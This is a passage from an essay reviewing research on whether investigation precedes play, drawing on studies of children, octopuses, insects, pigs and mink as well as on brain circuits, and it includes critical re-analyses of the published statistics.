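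A scientist who is tinkering may connect pieces of equipment to see what happens, with no prediction to test. This fits Berlyne's specific exploration poorly because she has no particular question. But she is not simply after stimulation, since a lively film would not satisfy her. Her attention is as focused as an investigator's, although the sequence of her actions may be as varied as a player's. She knows the equipment only in part, so only some of what she does satisfies Hutt's rule that play requires familiarity. *Not Playing by the Rules* proposes that the most distinctive feature of children's play may be their tendency to invent new goals and problems for themselves, which seems to describe the playful part of tinkering better. Left alone with a box of marbles, for example, children may set the box on top of the marbles to make a car. The scientist may likewise set herself a pointless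 challenge, then drop it to investigate when something odd happens.

It also matters whether this is her job. In *#2. What Exactly Is Play?*, the psychologist Peter Gray treats choosing and directing one's own activity as a mark of play, so on his view tinkering under a manager's instructions would be less playful. Burghardt's condition about current survival raises a related doubt about whether tinkering for a wage is play. Lillard finds the same problem in baseball, which begins as children's stickball and at some point becomes work.

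The criteria come closest to agreement on the child who uses a banana as a phone. The child knows what a banana is, enjoys the conversation and is making an incomplete phone call with the wrong object. Only the function of the behaviour is in dispute. According to Lillard, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that pretending teaches children to separate a thing from what it stands for, while Piaget thought it showed that they already could. In a thesis, Hughes found no evidence that symbolic play has a unique role in cognitive development. Substituting one object for another is not enough for pretence, though. Lillard points out that someone who stirs coffee with a pen is probably not pretending that the pen is a spoon. The banana case looks easy because its description already includes what the child has in mind.

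### Kinds, a continuum or several dimensions

The best argument that investigation and play are two kinds of behaviour is that several changes happen together. Attention and facial expression changed together in Hutt's study, and Hughes's measurements of sequences and arousal also support this argument. We would expect such changes if children deal with an object in one way when they do not know what it does and in another when they think they do. But two kinds do not account for the bored viewer, and Hutt herself described an intermediate stage.

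That stage is easier to accommodate on a continuum. In 1980 Krasnor and Pepler proposed that behaviour is more playful the more it is intrinsically motivated, nonliteral, enjoyable and flexible. Gray likewise holds that an activity is play "to the degree" that it has his four characteristics. The strongest argument for this view is that it requires no exact boundary, which would be arbitrary in cases such as stickball turning into a career. The experiment by Smith and Vollstedt fits it too, since adults were more likely to see play the more a scene had certain features. However, a low position on the scale does not identify behaviour as investigation, because investigating a toy, filling in a tax form and running from a dog are all not very playful. Placing investigation at one end and play at the other would not help classify the bored viewer, who is not halfway between them.

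The third option is to rate each activity separately for how much it serves to reduce uncertainty, relieve monotony and exercise a familiar activity for its own sake. An activity can then score high on more than one. The girls building the giraffe's house would score high on solving a problem and on pretending, and the tinkering scientist would not have to be put in a single category. The best argument for this option is that an activity can meet one criterion without meeting the others, as the hard cases show.

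Hutt's later work with Reena Bhavnani gives some evidence that investigation and inventive play are separate. Of 98 nursery children who met a new toy, 20 did not investigate it, 47 investigated it and then did very little else with it, and 31 went on to use it inventively. Investigation and inventive play also predicted different things when Hutt and Bhavnani retested 48 of the children at primary school. On a test of original thinking, girls who had only investigated scored about the same as girls who had not investigated (39.8 against 36.2), while those who had played inventively scored 61.5. The inventive boys also scored far above the boys who had only investigated (76.3 against 44.9). However, only five inventive girls took the test, and the boys who had only investigated scored higher than the three who had not investigated, who averaged 24.5.

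These three groups cannot show that the dimensions are fully independent, because Hutt and Bhavnani had no category for children who play with a toy without investigating it. If such children are common, investigation and play can vary separately and are clearly better treated as dimensions, but if they are rare, play depends on investigation in some way, and a scheme of independent dimensions would hide that dependence.

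## Does play follow inspection in children?

In Hutt's account, a child given a new toy starts with inspection, the opening phase of investigation, and plays later. Some writers confuse this with the claim that play replaces inspection as children get older. Either could be true without the other. If ten-year-olds still inspect every new gadget before playing with it, play follows inspection but has not replaced it. Play could also replace inspection without following it in any one encounter, if toddlers switch between the two from the first minute but inspect a little less each year.

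### One encounter with a new toy

In *Exploratory behavior and human development* (1973), Nunnally and Lemond divided a child's encounter with an object into more steps than Hutt had. In their scheme, the child notices the object, inspects it by eye, handles it, plays with it and, once bored, looks for something else. Hutt had likened play to diversive exploration, but this scheme separates the two, treating diversive exploration as the last step.

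*Exploring a Novel Object by Preschool Children* (1983) describes two tests of this order, using a version of Hutt's box whose lever set off lights as well as sounds. Preschoolers and first-graders had one session with the box, in familiar surroundings, along with three toys they already knew. The session lasted ten minutes in one study and fifteen in the other, and observers recorded what the children did using a checklist of twelve kinds of behaviour. The children typically explored first and played later, but they also moved back and forth between neighbouring kinds of exploration and between exploring and playing. The researchers concluded that there was "no clear sequential order between exploration and play".

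The box may have made it hard to tell whether inspection came before play. Children handled it more than they looked at it or asked about it, so a child testing the lever would often have made the same movement as a child enjoying the lights.

An average order is compatible with a lot of switching. Suppose that every child starts by inspecting. In each ten-second interval, an inspecting child turns to play with probability a, and a playing child goes back to inspecting with probability b. The probability that a child is playing after t intervals is then

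P(t) = a/(a + b) · [1 − (1 − a − b)^t]

With the invented values a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, P is 0.20 after one interval, 0.34 after two and 0.55 after five, and it levels off at 0.67. Averaged over many children, inspection falls and play rises, even though no child learns anything and a playing child is as likely to go back to inspecting at the end as at the start.

So a falling average for inspection is weak evidence that children play because they have learned what the toy does. If learning is responsible, b should drop as the child has less left to learn about the toy and jump when the child discovers something. Hutt's remark that children went back to investigating when they discovered something in the middle of a game is therefore better evidence than her average curves. The decline she saw also took place over six sessions on different days, which is much slower than this kind of switching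 would normally produce.

Hughes also saw inspection generally come before play in her sixteen preschoolers. Their acts followed a more predictable sequence in exploration than in play. She thought play could vary more because it has little direct consequence for survival.

Two things could have exaggerated the difference she measured. The exploration came on the first day, when the adult and the procedure were new as well as the toy. Estimates of uncertainty also tend to be too low when there are few observations. If four acts are equally likely to come next, the uncertainty is 2 bits, but estimates from only four observed transitions will average 1.32 bits, because some of the acts will usually be missing from the record. Children usually inspect a toy for less time than they play with it, so the record of inspection is likely to be shorter and will look more rigid than it is unless the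 analyst corrects for length.

It is easier to test whether play follows inspection with a puzzle than with a box, because an observer can see when the child has solved the puzzle. Barnett and Wade, in *Children's play and the processing of information*, videotaped preschool children for fifteen minutes with either a simple or a complex toy puzzle. The time the children took to solve it depended on its complexity and their previous practice. Once they had solved it, they began to manipulate it in other ways. This supports the idea that play begins after a child has found the answer, although solving a puzzle is a more definite task than finding out what a box does.

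Evidence that inspection fades is less consistent than Hutt's steep trends suggest. *The effects of novelty on the young child's exploration of objects*, a thesis, reports that young children explored a new object significantly more than the more popular of two familiar ones. They seemed to explore it less over four ten-minute sessions, but the decline was not statistically significant. Four sessions may have been too few to show a clear decline, since Hutt used six.

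Play does not always follow inspection, either. Only 31 of the 78 nursery children who investigated Hutt and Bhavnani's toy went on to use it inventively. Of the 45 boys, 25 did so, compared with 6 of the 33 girls. However, Hutt and Bhavnani were looking for imaginative uses. A girl who investigated the toy and then worked it a few more times for fun would probably have counted as doing "very little else" with it, so the figures understate how often some kind of play followed.

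Across these studies, children tend to inspect a new toy before they play with it, but they often go back to inspecting it, and many hardly play with it at all.

### Heart rate

Hughes and Hutt looked for a physical difference between inspection and play in *Heart-rate correlates of childhood activities* (1979). *The effect of music familiarity on preschoolers' heart rate during musical engagement* (2026) describes their work with two-year-olds and an unfamiliar toy. The important measure was heart rate variability, the fluctuation in the time between beats. Gaps of 600, 700 and 650 milliseconds vary more than gaps of 645, 650 and 655, but both sets average 650, so the heart rate is the same.

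Heart rate variability fell while the children were engaged with the toy, and it fell further the more attention and mental effort they needed. It was lower during exploration than during play. Heart rate also dropped a little during exploration, but not significantly. Later researchers have regularly found such a drop when something new appears, and they link it to the orienting response that Pavlov saw in dogs.

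This casts doubt on the claim that heart rate is higher in exploration than in play. Later writers have credited that claim to Hutt's 1966 study, but they may have confused lower heart-rate variability with a faster pulse.

The lower variability is good evidence that children concentrate harder when they explore, as Hutt had judged from their faces. Lower variability alone cannot identify exploration, since a child absorbed in a difficult game might show the same change. It also does not show which activity comes first.

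### From infancy to school age

Hutt supposed that babies mostly investigate, because nearly everything is new to them. Belsky and Most tested a similar idea in *From exploration to play* (1981), which compared infants aged 7½ to 21 months. Those up to 10½ months old mainly explored the toys and never pretended with them. From about nine months, infants also named objects as they handled them. Pretending appeared at twelve months, alongside exploring and naming, and later displaced exploration. Belsky and Most observed different infants at each age, so they did not follow any child through the change.

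Zelazo and Kearsley, in *The Emergence of Functional Play in Infants*, watched 64 infants, sixteen at each of four ages, during fifteen minutes of free play. At 9½ months, 87% of the infants' active play was "stereotypical", which meant mouthing, waving, banging or fingering toys indiscriminately. By 15½ months, 52% of active play was "functional", which meant using realistic toys for their proper purposes. Between these ages, infants went through a phase of "relational" play, typically putting objects together, which made up 35% of active play at 13½ months.

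The two studies report similar behavior at each age but label it differently. Belsky and Most described the youngest infants as exploring, while Zelazo and Kearsley described theirs as playing, although those infants mostly banged and mouthed toys. Belsky and Most counted play mainly as pretending, so by their definition it could not begin until infants were able to pretend. Part of the shift "from exploration to play" therefore comes from the definition. A baby who cannot yet pretend but has banged the same cup every day for a week may well be playing.

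The psychologist Anthony Pellegrini and his colleagues studied older children, recording how preschoolers spent their time in ordinary classrooms. Exploration took up only 2% to 15% of the behaviour they observed. Across similar studies, play with objects took up 18% to 30%. Pellegrini counted building things separately, at 15% to 17%, because a child who is building cares about the product. Using objects as tools took up 19% to 23%.

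The variation in these figures suggests that play has not replaced exploration by the age of four, though the figures may look like evidence that it has. Exploration was highest when there were new objects to explore, as when children came back to their classrooms after the winter holidays, even though the children were slightly older by then. This makes sense if the amount of exploration depends on how much in the room is new, since a classroom that children have used for months contains little that is new. Pellegrini also notes that few researchers have documented age differences in exploration during the preschool years, and that play with objects declines after those years.

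*Object exploration is facilitated by the physical and social environment* reports a study of children in child-care centres, where observers recorded simple exploration of objects in 46% of 6,419 observation intervals and complex exploration in 16%, or 62% in total. The gap between this total and Pellegrini's figures probably has more to do with what the observers counted than with the children, so comparing such percentages across ages would not show a reliable trend.

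### Does exploration become more varied with age?

Two recent studies avoided the problem of labels by recording children's individual actions instead of classifying them as exploration or play. Pelz and Kidd (2020), in *The elaboration of exploratory play*, gave a tablet game to 105 children aged 22 months to just over 12 years. The player takes food from a refrigerator, prepares it and feeds it to a monster, who may love the dish or spit it out. The game has no points and no set goal. A researcher demonstrated one touch and gave no other help. Pelz and Kidd analysed the first five minutes of play.

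They measured variety by compressing the list of each child's actions, the way a computer makes a ZIP file. Repetitive lists shrink more when compressed. This method detects patterns that a simple count would miss. A child who chooses three foods in the order ABCABCABC uses all three equally often, but the list compresses well because the sequence repeats. Longer lists make larger files, so Pelz and Kidd controlled statistically for the number of touches.

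Older children's actions were more varied (p = 0.0002). They also touched fewer parts of the screen that did nothing, and discovered more new items per touch. The last result is stronger than it looks because the older children made more touches, and discoveries per touch tend to fall with more touches in a game with a limited number of items. But age accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the variety score, and children of the same age differed widely. Pelz and Kidd also left out 21 children who stopped before five minutes, so their results do not cover children who quickly saw all they wanted.

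It is hard to tell whether the older children were playing more or investigating better. Hughes's results link variety to play, so the older children's more varied actions would suggest that they were playing more, but their higher rate of discovery suggests more efficient investigation. Pelz and Kidd, who treated the whole session as exploration, thought memory was probably part of the reason for the age difference. A younger child may have to repeat an action more often before remembering what it does.

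Colantonio, Bass and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play*, combined five studies with 432 children aged 3 to 11. They treated each session as a series of moves. At each move, the child stayed with the same thing, switched to another or ended the session, and the child's three scores were the proportions of these moves. For example, a child who clicks on a toy's fan twice, then a light, then the fan again, and then stops has made one stay, two switches and one end, for scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Since a session ends only once, the end score is in effect one divided by the number of moves, so shorter sessions have higher end scores.

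Two of the five studies used online toys. In the other three, some children opened sixteen envelopes containing small themed objects, and others clicked on shapes to hear science facts.

| Task | Stay | Switch | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | −0.18 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Online novel toys | −0.25 | +0.29 | −0.19 |
| Themed envelopes | +0.05 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Science facts | +0.05 | −0.12 | +0.23 |

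All the correlations in the first two rows are statistically significant, and none in the last two rows are. So the evidence that older children switch more and stay less comes only from the toys. Even with the toys, age explains only about 8% of the variation in switching (0.29² ≈ 0.08).

Pooling the tasks makes the end scores misleading. Across all tasks, older children appear to stop sooner, but with the toys they went on for longer. Colantonio and colleagues describe the older children as stopping early with the toys as well, but a negative correlation means the opposite. The reversal most likely arises because the studies with toys had the youngest children, and a child can click on a toy indefinitely but soon runs out of envelopes. Mixing the tasks therefore makes sessions seem to get shorter with age.

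This study cannot show whether play replaces inspection, because Colantonio and colleagues did not code the two separately. A four-year-old who rings the same bell five times gets a higher "stay" score, but the child may be playing or may still be learning what the bell does. A fall in "stay" scores with age is consistent with less play, less inspection or better memory.

Other research suggests that exploration narrows with age. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) describes young children as noisy, variable and unfocused, and links this to their success as learners. In her view, childhood evolved as a time to explore, before adults exploit what they have learned. In a foraging game in *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (Harhen, 2026), players decided when to leave one patch for another. Children and adolescents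 left sooner than adults, so they saw more of the environment in the time they had. But *Early environments and exploration in the preschool years* (Bass and Bonawitz, 2024) found that older preschoolers tried a greater number of different actions on a new toy than younger ones.

Colantonio and colleagues think the kind of task can explain much of the disagreement. Any part of a new toy might do something, so an efficient explorer tries them all, and older children are more efficient. When the task is to find an unlikely rule, adults rule out possibilities that children still test, so children search more widely. In games where the goal is to maximise rewards, working out the best place to look may be too hard for young children, who then choose more at random. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it. In any case, a change in how widely children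 explore would not show that play replaces inspection, since children can vary their actions in both.

The best evidence that play replaces inspection is therefore still the change in infancy, and that change depends partly on what counts as play. After infancy, the evidence better fits the view that children play in more ways as they grow and inspect whenever they meet something new. The object also matters. In the 1983 studies, interest in the box generally increased with age, but the oldest group of first-graders in the second study showed less interest, perhaps because they had little left to learn from a box with a lever.

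### Inventive play and later originality

Hutt and Bhavnani retested 48 of their nursery children at ages seven to ten to find out whether a child's response to one new toy reflected a lasting characteristic. They used the Wallach and Kogan tests of creative thinking, which ask for many answers to open questions, and scored originality by a weighted count of the answers that no other child gave.

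| Behaviour with the toy at nursery | Boys: number, mean originality (standard deviation) | Girls: number, mean originality (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not investigate | 3 boys, 24.5 (11.3) | 6 girls, 36.2 (15.8) |
| Investigated, did little else | 10 boys, 44.9 (21.7) | 14 girls, 39.8 (16.3) |
| Investigated, then played inventively | 10 boys, 76.3 (29.6) | 5 girls, 61.5 (20.2) |

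In a further analysis, Hutt and Bhavnani left out the children who had not investigated, ranked the rest by how creatively they had played, and compared this with their ranking for originality. The correlation was 0.516 for boys, which was statistically significant, and 0.368 for girls, which was not. Hutt ranked the children for play and Bhavnani ranked them for originality, which reduced the risk of one person's expectations influencing both rankings.

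These numbers don't support their conclusion that the association was stronger in boys. With 20 boys, a correlation of 0.516 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. For the 19 girls, the range is about −0.1 to 0.7. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so the association may not differ between the sexes.

The published significance tests for the boys also do not match the paper's table. Hutt and Bhavnani reported t = 4.51 for the difference between boys who played inventively and boys who only investigated, but the means, standard deviations and group sizes in the table give a t of about 2.7. That is still significant at the 5% level, but the evidence is much weaker, and the true difference could be anything from about 7 to 56 points. For the boys who investigated against the three who did not, they reported t = 2.78, but the same calculation gives about 1.5, which is not significant.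 The reported values for girls are much closer to the recalculated ones. The table may contain a misprint, but as it stands the only well-supported difference is between inventive players and the rest.

Even a precise correlation would not show that inventive play makes children original. Hutt and Bhavnani did not decide which children would play inventively, so the groups may have differed from the start. Their personality data suggest one such difference. The girls who had not investigated the toy described themselves as apprehensive, tense and reserved, while the inventive girls described themselves as assertive and independent. Teachers and parents both described all three boys who had not investigated the toy as lacking curiosity. A confident child is more likely to turn a strange toy into a game while an adult watches, and also more likely to offer an odd answer in a test. Confidence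 could therefore produce the whole correlation even if play contributed nothing.

Intelligence or talkativeness might also explain the link between inventive play and later test scores, since a child who gives more answers has more chances to give a unique one. Or inventive play could be an early sign of the ability the tests measure. Hutt and Bhavnani also retested only 10 of the 25 inventive boys and 5 of the 6 inventive girls, so one or two unusual children could move an average a long way, and the boys they could trace may not have been typical.

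A researcher testing for a causal effect would have to randomly assign children to conditions that do or do not encourage inventive play, then compare their originality years later. Nobody appears to have done this with Hutt's kind of toy, or even to have repeated the original follow-up from nursery to primary school.

The closest study is *Creativity and play in children* (Hargreaves, 1973), a Durham doctoral thesis on which Hutt gave advice. Hargreaves related children's scores on tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, to how they played with the same toys on four occasions, starting when the toys were new. He also studied how six- and seven-year-olds responded to different instructions about playing. He did not retest the children years later, so the thesis cannot confirm that early play predicts later originality. Pellegrini and Hou, who observed preschoolers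 over a year, similarly found that play was more closely related to creative uses of objects than exploration, building or tool use was.

Hargreaves concluded that the children differed in how they learned through play, but he attributed this to abilities such as divergent thinking. If he was right, Hutt and Bhavnani's inventive players were already more original than the other children when they first saw the toy.

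## Investigation and play in other animals

In 1956, Welker did not separate exploration from play in chimpanzees. Hutt later did so in children, whose faces are easy to read and who ask what a thing is. Observers have fewer such cues with other animals. To test whether they also investigate first and play afterwards, a researcher has to decide what counts as play in a pig or an octopus, and that decision affects the answer.

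### Octopuses

According to Toomey, in *“She’s Bouncing the Ball!” On the Uncanny Way Octopuses Play*, the octopus and mammal lineages split about 670 million years ago. If octopuses, like children, investigate and then play, this behavior almost certainly arose separately in the two lineages.

The psychologist Jennifer Mather and the marine biologist Roland Anderson published the first experiment on the question in 1999. Mather's *To boldly go where no mollusc has gone before* describes how they gave each of eight giant Pacific octopuses at the Seattle Aquarium an empty pill bottle, weighted to float at the surface of a tank with a slow current. Each octopus had ten trials, and a trial ended when the animal had not touched the bottle for 30 minutes. The bottles were black or white and rough or smooth, because octopuses see brightness better than colour and are sensitive to texture.

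All eight octopuses touched the bottle with their suckers, curled an arm round it or pressed it to the mouth, which Mather and Anderson counted as investigation. According to Discover magazine, they brought the bottle to the mouth first, in case it was food. Contact declined within each trial but not from one trial to the next, so the octopuses lost interest during a trial and recovered it by the next one, as Berlyne's rats partly did.

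Two of the octopuses also shot jets of water at the bottle, which drifted to the far end of the tank, and waited until the current brought it back. Each repeated this more than twenty times. After the sixteenth time, Anderson telephoned Mather to tell her that the octopus was bouncing a ball.

Mather used a criterion close to Burghardt's, that play has no immediate benefit and consists of repeated or exaggerated actions out of their normal sequence. Octopuses normally jet water to swim, clean out a den, dig up clams and drive off scavenging fish. As with the fish, the two octopuses may have been trying to drive the bottle away, and the current kept returning it. Mather replies that an octopus repelling the bottle looked quite different, holding it away with one or two suckers on an outstretched arm. That is a fair point, but waiting for the bottle to return does not show that the octopuses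 were playing, since an octopus that has just got rid of a nuisance also has nothing to do until it comes back. Turning off the current would be a better test, because an octopus should then fetch the bottle if it is playing and leave it if it is irritated.

Two of the eight octopuses played, so the proportion of octopuses that would play could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. Because so few animals played, the experiment also provides little evidence about the order of investigation and play.

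A later experiment with the common octopus, *Octopus vulgaris*, is more informative. *When do octopuses play?* (2006) reports that fourteen animals received two Lego objects and two kinds of food on seven consecutive days. Nine showed what the researchers called play-like behaviour. They passed a block from arm to arm, pushed it away and pulled it back, or towed it along. Most of this happened on days three to six, after the animals had explored the blocks and got used to them. Mather adds that interest later faded, which is the rise and fall that Hutt suspected in the children she studied but could not demonstrate.

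*Exploration and habituation in intact free moving Octopus vulgaris* (Kuba, Byrne and colleagues, 2006) appears to describe the same experiment, focusing on habituation. Every octopus lost interest within a trial, but only five of the fourteen showed a significant loss across trials. The nine that found something to do with the blocks may be the nine that kept returning to them, but the totals alone don't establish this.

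The researchers decided what was play-like by counting repetitions. This is a sensible rule for an animal without facial expressions, but it rules out brief play and could count an octopus as playing when it is testing a block by pulling it several times. Toomey explains that a curious octopus can investigate for a long time because each thing it feels leads it to another, as when the ridges on a shell lead it to the smooth hollow inside. Kuba, Gutnick and Burghardt (2014), in *Learning from play in octopus*, admit that Burghardt's criteria are hard to apply to most cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. The criteria require play to be an altered version of normal behaviour, and biologists know too little about how most cephalopods normally behave to say what an altered version would be. When they wrote, they knew of only four papers on exploration and play in octopuses,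 covering two species. Jarmoluk and Pelled (2025), in *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides*, have since described play in another species.

Still, the timing in the common octopus is what Hutt's account predicts, and it is hard to attribute to anything peculiar to children, such as language or a wish to please the adult in the room. *When do octopuses play?* concludes that vertebrates and octopuses very probably evolved play independently. One plausible reason that investigation comes before play in both children and octopuses is that an animal has to know roughly what a thing does before it can do much with it.

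### Bees and flies

Two recent studies extend the claim to insects. In 2022 Samadi Galpayage Dona, Lars Chittka and colleagues let 45 bumblebees walk from their nest to a feeding area along a clear path with small wooden balls on either side. Many bees left the path and rolled the balls, between once and 117 times each, although they got no food for it. In a second experiment, bees that had found balls in a chamber of one colour later preferred a chamber of that colour. Younger bees rolled more balls than older ones.

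The team checked this behaviour against all five of Burghardt's criteria and argued that the bees were not looking for food, clearing a path or trying to mate. The study was designed to test whether bees play, not whether they inspect objects before playing with them. However, dozens of returns to the same plain balls make it unlikely that the bees were still learning what balls do.

The evidence from fruit flies is thinner. Tilman Triphan, Wolf Huetteroth and colleagues gave flies access to a small spinning carousel. Many flies avoided it, but some returned repeatedly for long rides, and when two carousels spun in turn, some flies moved to whichever was spinning. The researchers called this "play-like" because the flies sought out the movement voluntarily and gained no evident benefit. These criteria alone cannot distinguish play from diversive exploration. A fly riding a carousel in a small,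 bare chamber may resemble a monkey pressing a lever for light in a bare cage. The study also does not show that the flies first inspected the carousel and only later rode it for its own sake.

### Pigs

Pigs investigate nearly everything, usually with the snout. David Wood-Gush and Klaus Vestergaard showed in 1991 that piglets preferred a pen with a new object to a pen with a familiar one. *Effects of environmental enrichment on behaviour, physiology and performance of pigs*, a review, distinguishes exploration prompted by encountering something unfamiliar from "inquisitive exploration", in which the pig goes looking for novelty. Inquisitive exploration resembles Berlyne's diversive exploration, except that the pig seeks novelty specifically, while a bored animal seeks any stimulation.

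It is harder to say when pigs are playing. *Nosing Around* (Horback, 2014) lists actions that researchers use as markers of play. A pig on its own may hop on the spot, scamper with its ears flapping, whirl round, toss its head, carry an object or shake it from side to side. These actions are easy to recognise, and hardly any of them help a pig find out what an object is. *Mammalian play* (2001) suggests that such movements train an animal to recover from a sudden loss of control, such as a fall.

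One experiment on pigs seems to contradict Hutt's order of exploration before play. In *Investigating the Reward Cycle of Play in Pigs (Sus scrofa)*, Lidfors, Farhadi and colleagues (2021) put ten pairs of growing pigs, for fifteen minutes at a time, into an arena with two each of six objects, including brushes, traffic cones and Wellington boots. Play with objects and running about were most frequent in the first five minutes, while exploring the pen was more frequent in the last ten. Exploring the pen also increased over the following weeks.

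The observers' categories probably explain most of this. They counted mouthing, sniffing and pawing as interactions with the objects, so a pig investigating a traffic cone would have scored much like a pig playing with one. "Exploration" meant attention to the pen, which the pigs turned to once the objects began to lose their appeal. That fits the last step in Nunnally and Lemond's scheme for children, in which a child bored with a toy looks for something else. Lidfors and colleagues similarly suggest that the pigs were making up for the objects' fading novelty. The pigs may have run about early on because they had been let out of a small holding pen into a larger space, which makes calves run too.

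Novelty alone did not sustain the pigs' interest either. The three most popular objects were new to all the pigs, but pigs that had lived with ropes and balls behaved much the same in the arena as pigs that had not. In *Individual play patterns stimulated by a familiar object are group-driven*, fifteen groups of four sibling pigs received two tug ropes they already knew. They spent 56.6% of a half-hour test playing, nearly all of it with the ropes. Because the ropes were familiar, the pigs were unlikely to be investigating them, even though the observers counted any play directed at the toy. However, according to the same review that describes inquisitive exploration, pigs may turn to aggression once an object stops being new.

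### Boredom in mink

Animals in bare cages pose a different problem, because one researcher may call them bored and another apathetic. This happened to one set of piglets, which Wood-Gush described as bored in a paper with one colleague and as apathetic in a paper with another. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, set out to tell these states apart by what each predicts:

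- a bored animal should take more interest than usual in stimuli of every kind, including unpleasant ones;
- an apathetic animal should take less interest in all of them;
- an animal that has lost the capacity for pleasure, a symptom of depression, should take less interest in rewards in particular.

This is close to a direct test for diversive exploration, provided the animal encounters many kinds of stimuli, including some it would normally avoid.

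The subjects were 29 mink about ten months old. For seven months, sixteen had lived in plain wire cages with a nest box. The other thirteen had the same cage and a tunnel to a second one twice as wide, with running water to wade in, shelves, and objects such as rubber dog toys. The experimenters added something new to it each month. They then presented all the mink with ten stimuli, usually for five minutes each. Four were meant to be unpleasant (a puff of air, the silhouette of an eagle, a handling glove and the smell of bobcat urine). Another four, such as a maraca and a scented candle, had no particular significance for mink. The last two, meant to be rewarding, were a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase, and, for males, the faeces of females.

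The mink from plain cages did not seem apathetic. They touched all kinds of stimuli sooner than the enriched mink did (p = 0.003). They also looked at and touched the stimuli for longer, although within the separate categories this difference was statistically clear only for neutral stimuli. They ate more treats as well (p = 0.037), but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The only mink that slept through more than half of a test were a few enriched ones.

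Curiosity does not seem to explain the result fully. Mink that had received a new toy every month may have found a plastic bottle or a maraca less novel than did mink that had seen only wire, but the glove was familiar to all of them from handling, and the mink from plain cages were quicker to touch the unpleasant things too. A more serious complication is that the enriched mink had other things to do, such as playing in running water next door, so their lack of interest in a candle may be due as much to competition for their attention as to an absence of boredom. Meagher and Mason reduced this problem by starting a test only when the enriched mink had come back to the ordinary cage.

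The experimenters did not separate investigation from play in the animals' contact with the stimuli, so a mink chasing the toothbrush and a mink sniffing the candle both counted as interested. The experiment therefore cannot show whether boredom leads to play, but it does show that boredom can produce behaviour that looks exactly like investigation. A bored mink turns its head towards a candle, approaches and sniffs it, as a curious mink would. The difference is that the bored mink will examine a wider range of things.

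The mink results also bear on whether boredom is a state of low arousal, as Hebb thought, or of high arousal. Mink in plain cages spend more time lying still with their eyes open, and mink that did this more tended to show more interest in the stimuli. Earlier work had found that lying awake is not associated with higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol. These findings slightly favour Hebb's view, but the link between lying awake and interest was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and Meagher and Mason say it needs to be replicated.

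Their main result may not hold everywhere, since other studies disagree on whether bare housing makes animals explore more or less, perhaps because most of them tested only one or two stimuli and did not account for fear. According to *Early-life enrichment in American mink (Neogale vison)*, enrichment has sometimes increased curious responses in mink. That is possible if enrichment both relieves boredom, which would reduce an animal's approaches to new things, and makes it bolder, which would increase them.

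### Hunger and fear

If Hutt was right about play, hunger or fear should stop it easily. Horback goes further, writing that play occurs only when an animal's primary needs have been met. This is partly true by definition, because Burghardt's list already requires a healthy animal free from stress. Observers who apply the list strictly will never record play in a starving pig, whatever the pig does. The claim can be tested if observers identify play by its form and then vary the animal's condition. AWRN's *Understanding the Significance of Play Behaviour to Animal Welfare in the Pig*, a project summary from a British research network, notes that challenges such as hunger reduce play in young mammals.

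Octopuses may differ. In the Lego experiment, play-like behaviour did not differ significantly between sessions held 2 hours after feeding and those held 24 hours after. But a day without food may not make an octopus hungry enough to change its play, and a comparison of fourteen animals could easily miss a moderate effect.

Investigation appears to withstand hunger and fear better than play does. Hungry rats examine something new before they eat, as Berlyne pointed out. In Meagher and Mason's experiment, the mink showed clear signs of fear, such as retreating or screaming, mostly at the things meant to be unpleasant. They took 89 seconds on average to touch the glove but only 11 to touch the maraca, yet they watched the glove for about half of the five minutes, roughly as long as they watched the candle. Fear kept them at a distance without ending their interest. They spent three minutes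 in contact with the bobcat urine, but few of them showed any fear of it.

Diversive exploration is the least studied of the three in this respect. The mink from plain cages ate as much ordinary food as the others, so hunger does not explain why they took more treats. They were also no more or less fearful. But no mink was deliberately made hungry or frightened, so the experiment shows only that boredom can raise interest without increased hunger or fear.

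### Brain circuits

If investigation and play are separate, different parts of the brain might control them. Studies of investigation point to the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus. Mehran Ahmadlou and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2021 that mice need certain inhibitory cells there to decide to investigate an object or another mouse. These cells receive signals from the front of the cortex and inhibit the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region also involved in defence. When the researchers made the cells more active, the mice investigated more deeply. A year later, Takaya Ogasawara, Ilya Monosov and colleagues found cells in the same region of monkeys' brains that became active when the monkeys expected to see a new object. Inactivating the region made the monkeys seek novelty less, and many of the dopamine cells that respond to ordinary rewards did not seem to be involved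 in novelty seeking.

This supports Berlyne's view that looking for something new is more than a way of getting food or another external reward. It is less informative about play than it may seem, because Ahmadlou's team defined "deep" investigation as biting, grabbing and carrying an object, as opposed to only sniffing it, and Horback lists carrying an object among the markers of play in pigs. A mouse that carries off a new object might be examining it or playing with it, so the circuit may serve both.

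The best evidence on play comes from rats. Natalie Gloveli, Michael Brecht and colleagues reported in 2023 that blocking the periaqueductal gray interfered with rats' play and their response to tickling. They identified play by social behavior, in which the rats chased and wrestled with a person's hand and gave the high-pitched calls that rats make when they play. Cells in the lateral columns of the periaqueductal gray fired strongly during both play and tickling, and conditions that made the rats anxious suppressed those cells. Switching off the lateral columns also disrupted play. Earlier work had shown that rats still play after losing the cortex, so the cortex does not generate play.

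The two sets of results suggest that cells in the zona incerta that start an investigation inhibit the periaqueductal gray, which play depends on, so that an animal does one or the other. This fits the behavior of Hutt's children, who stopped playing and went back to inspecting when they discovered something. But the periaqueductal gray has many kinds of cell with different functions, and the cells that the zona incerta inhibits may not be the ones that fire in play. The experiments also used different species, and one involved objects while the other involved wrestling.

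The decisive experiment would be to silence each circuit in turn in the same animals, both when they first inspect a new object and later, when they are used to it and play with it. If investigation and play are separate, silencing the zona incerta should stop the inspection but not the play, and silencing the lateral columns should do the reverse. Neither team tried this, and rats and mice are poorly suited to it because most of the play that researchers study in them is with other animals.

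## The objection that children investigate by playing

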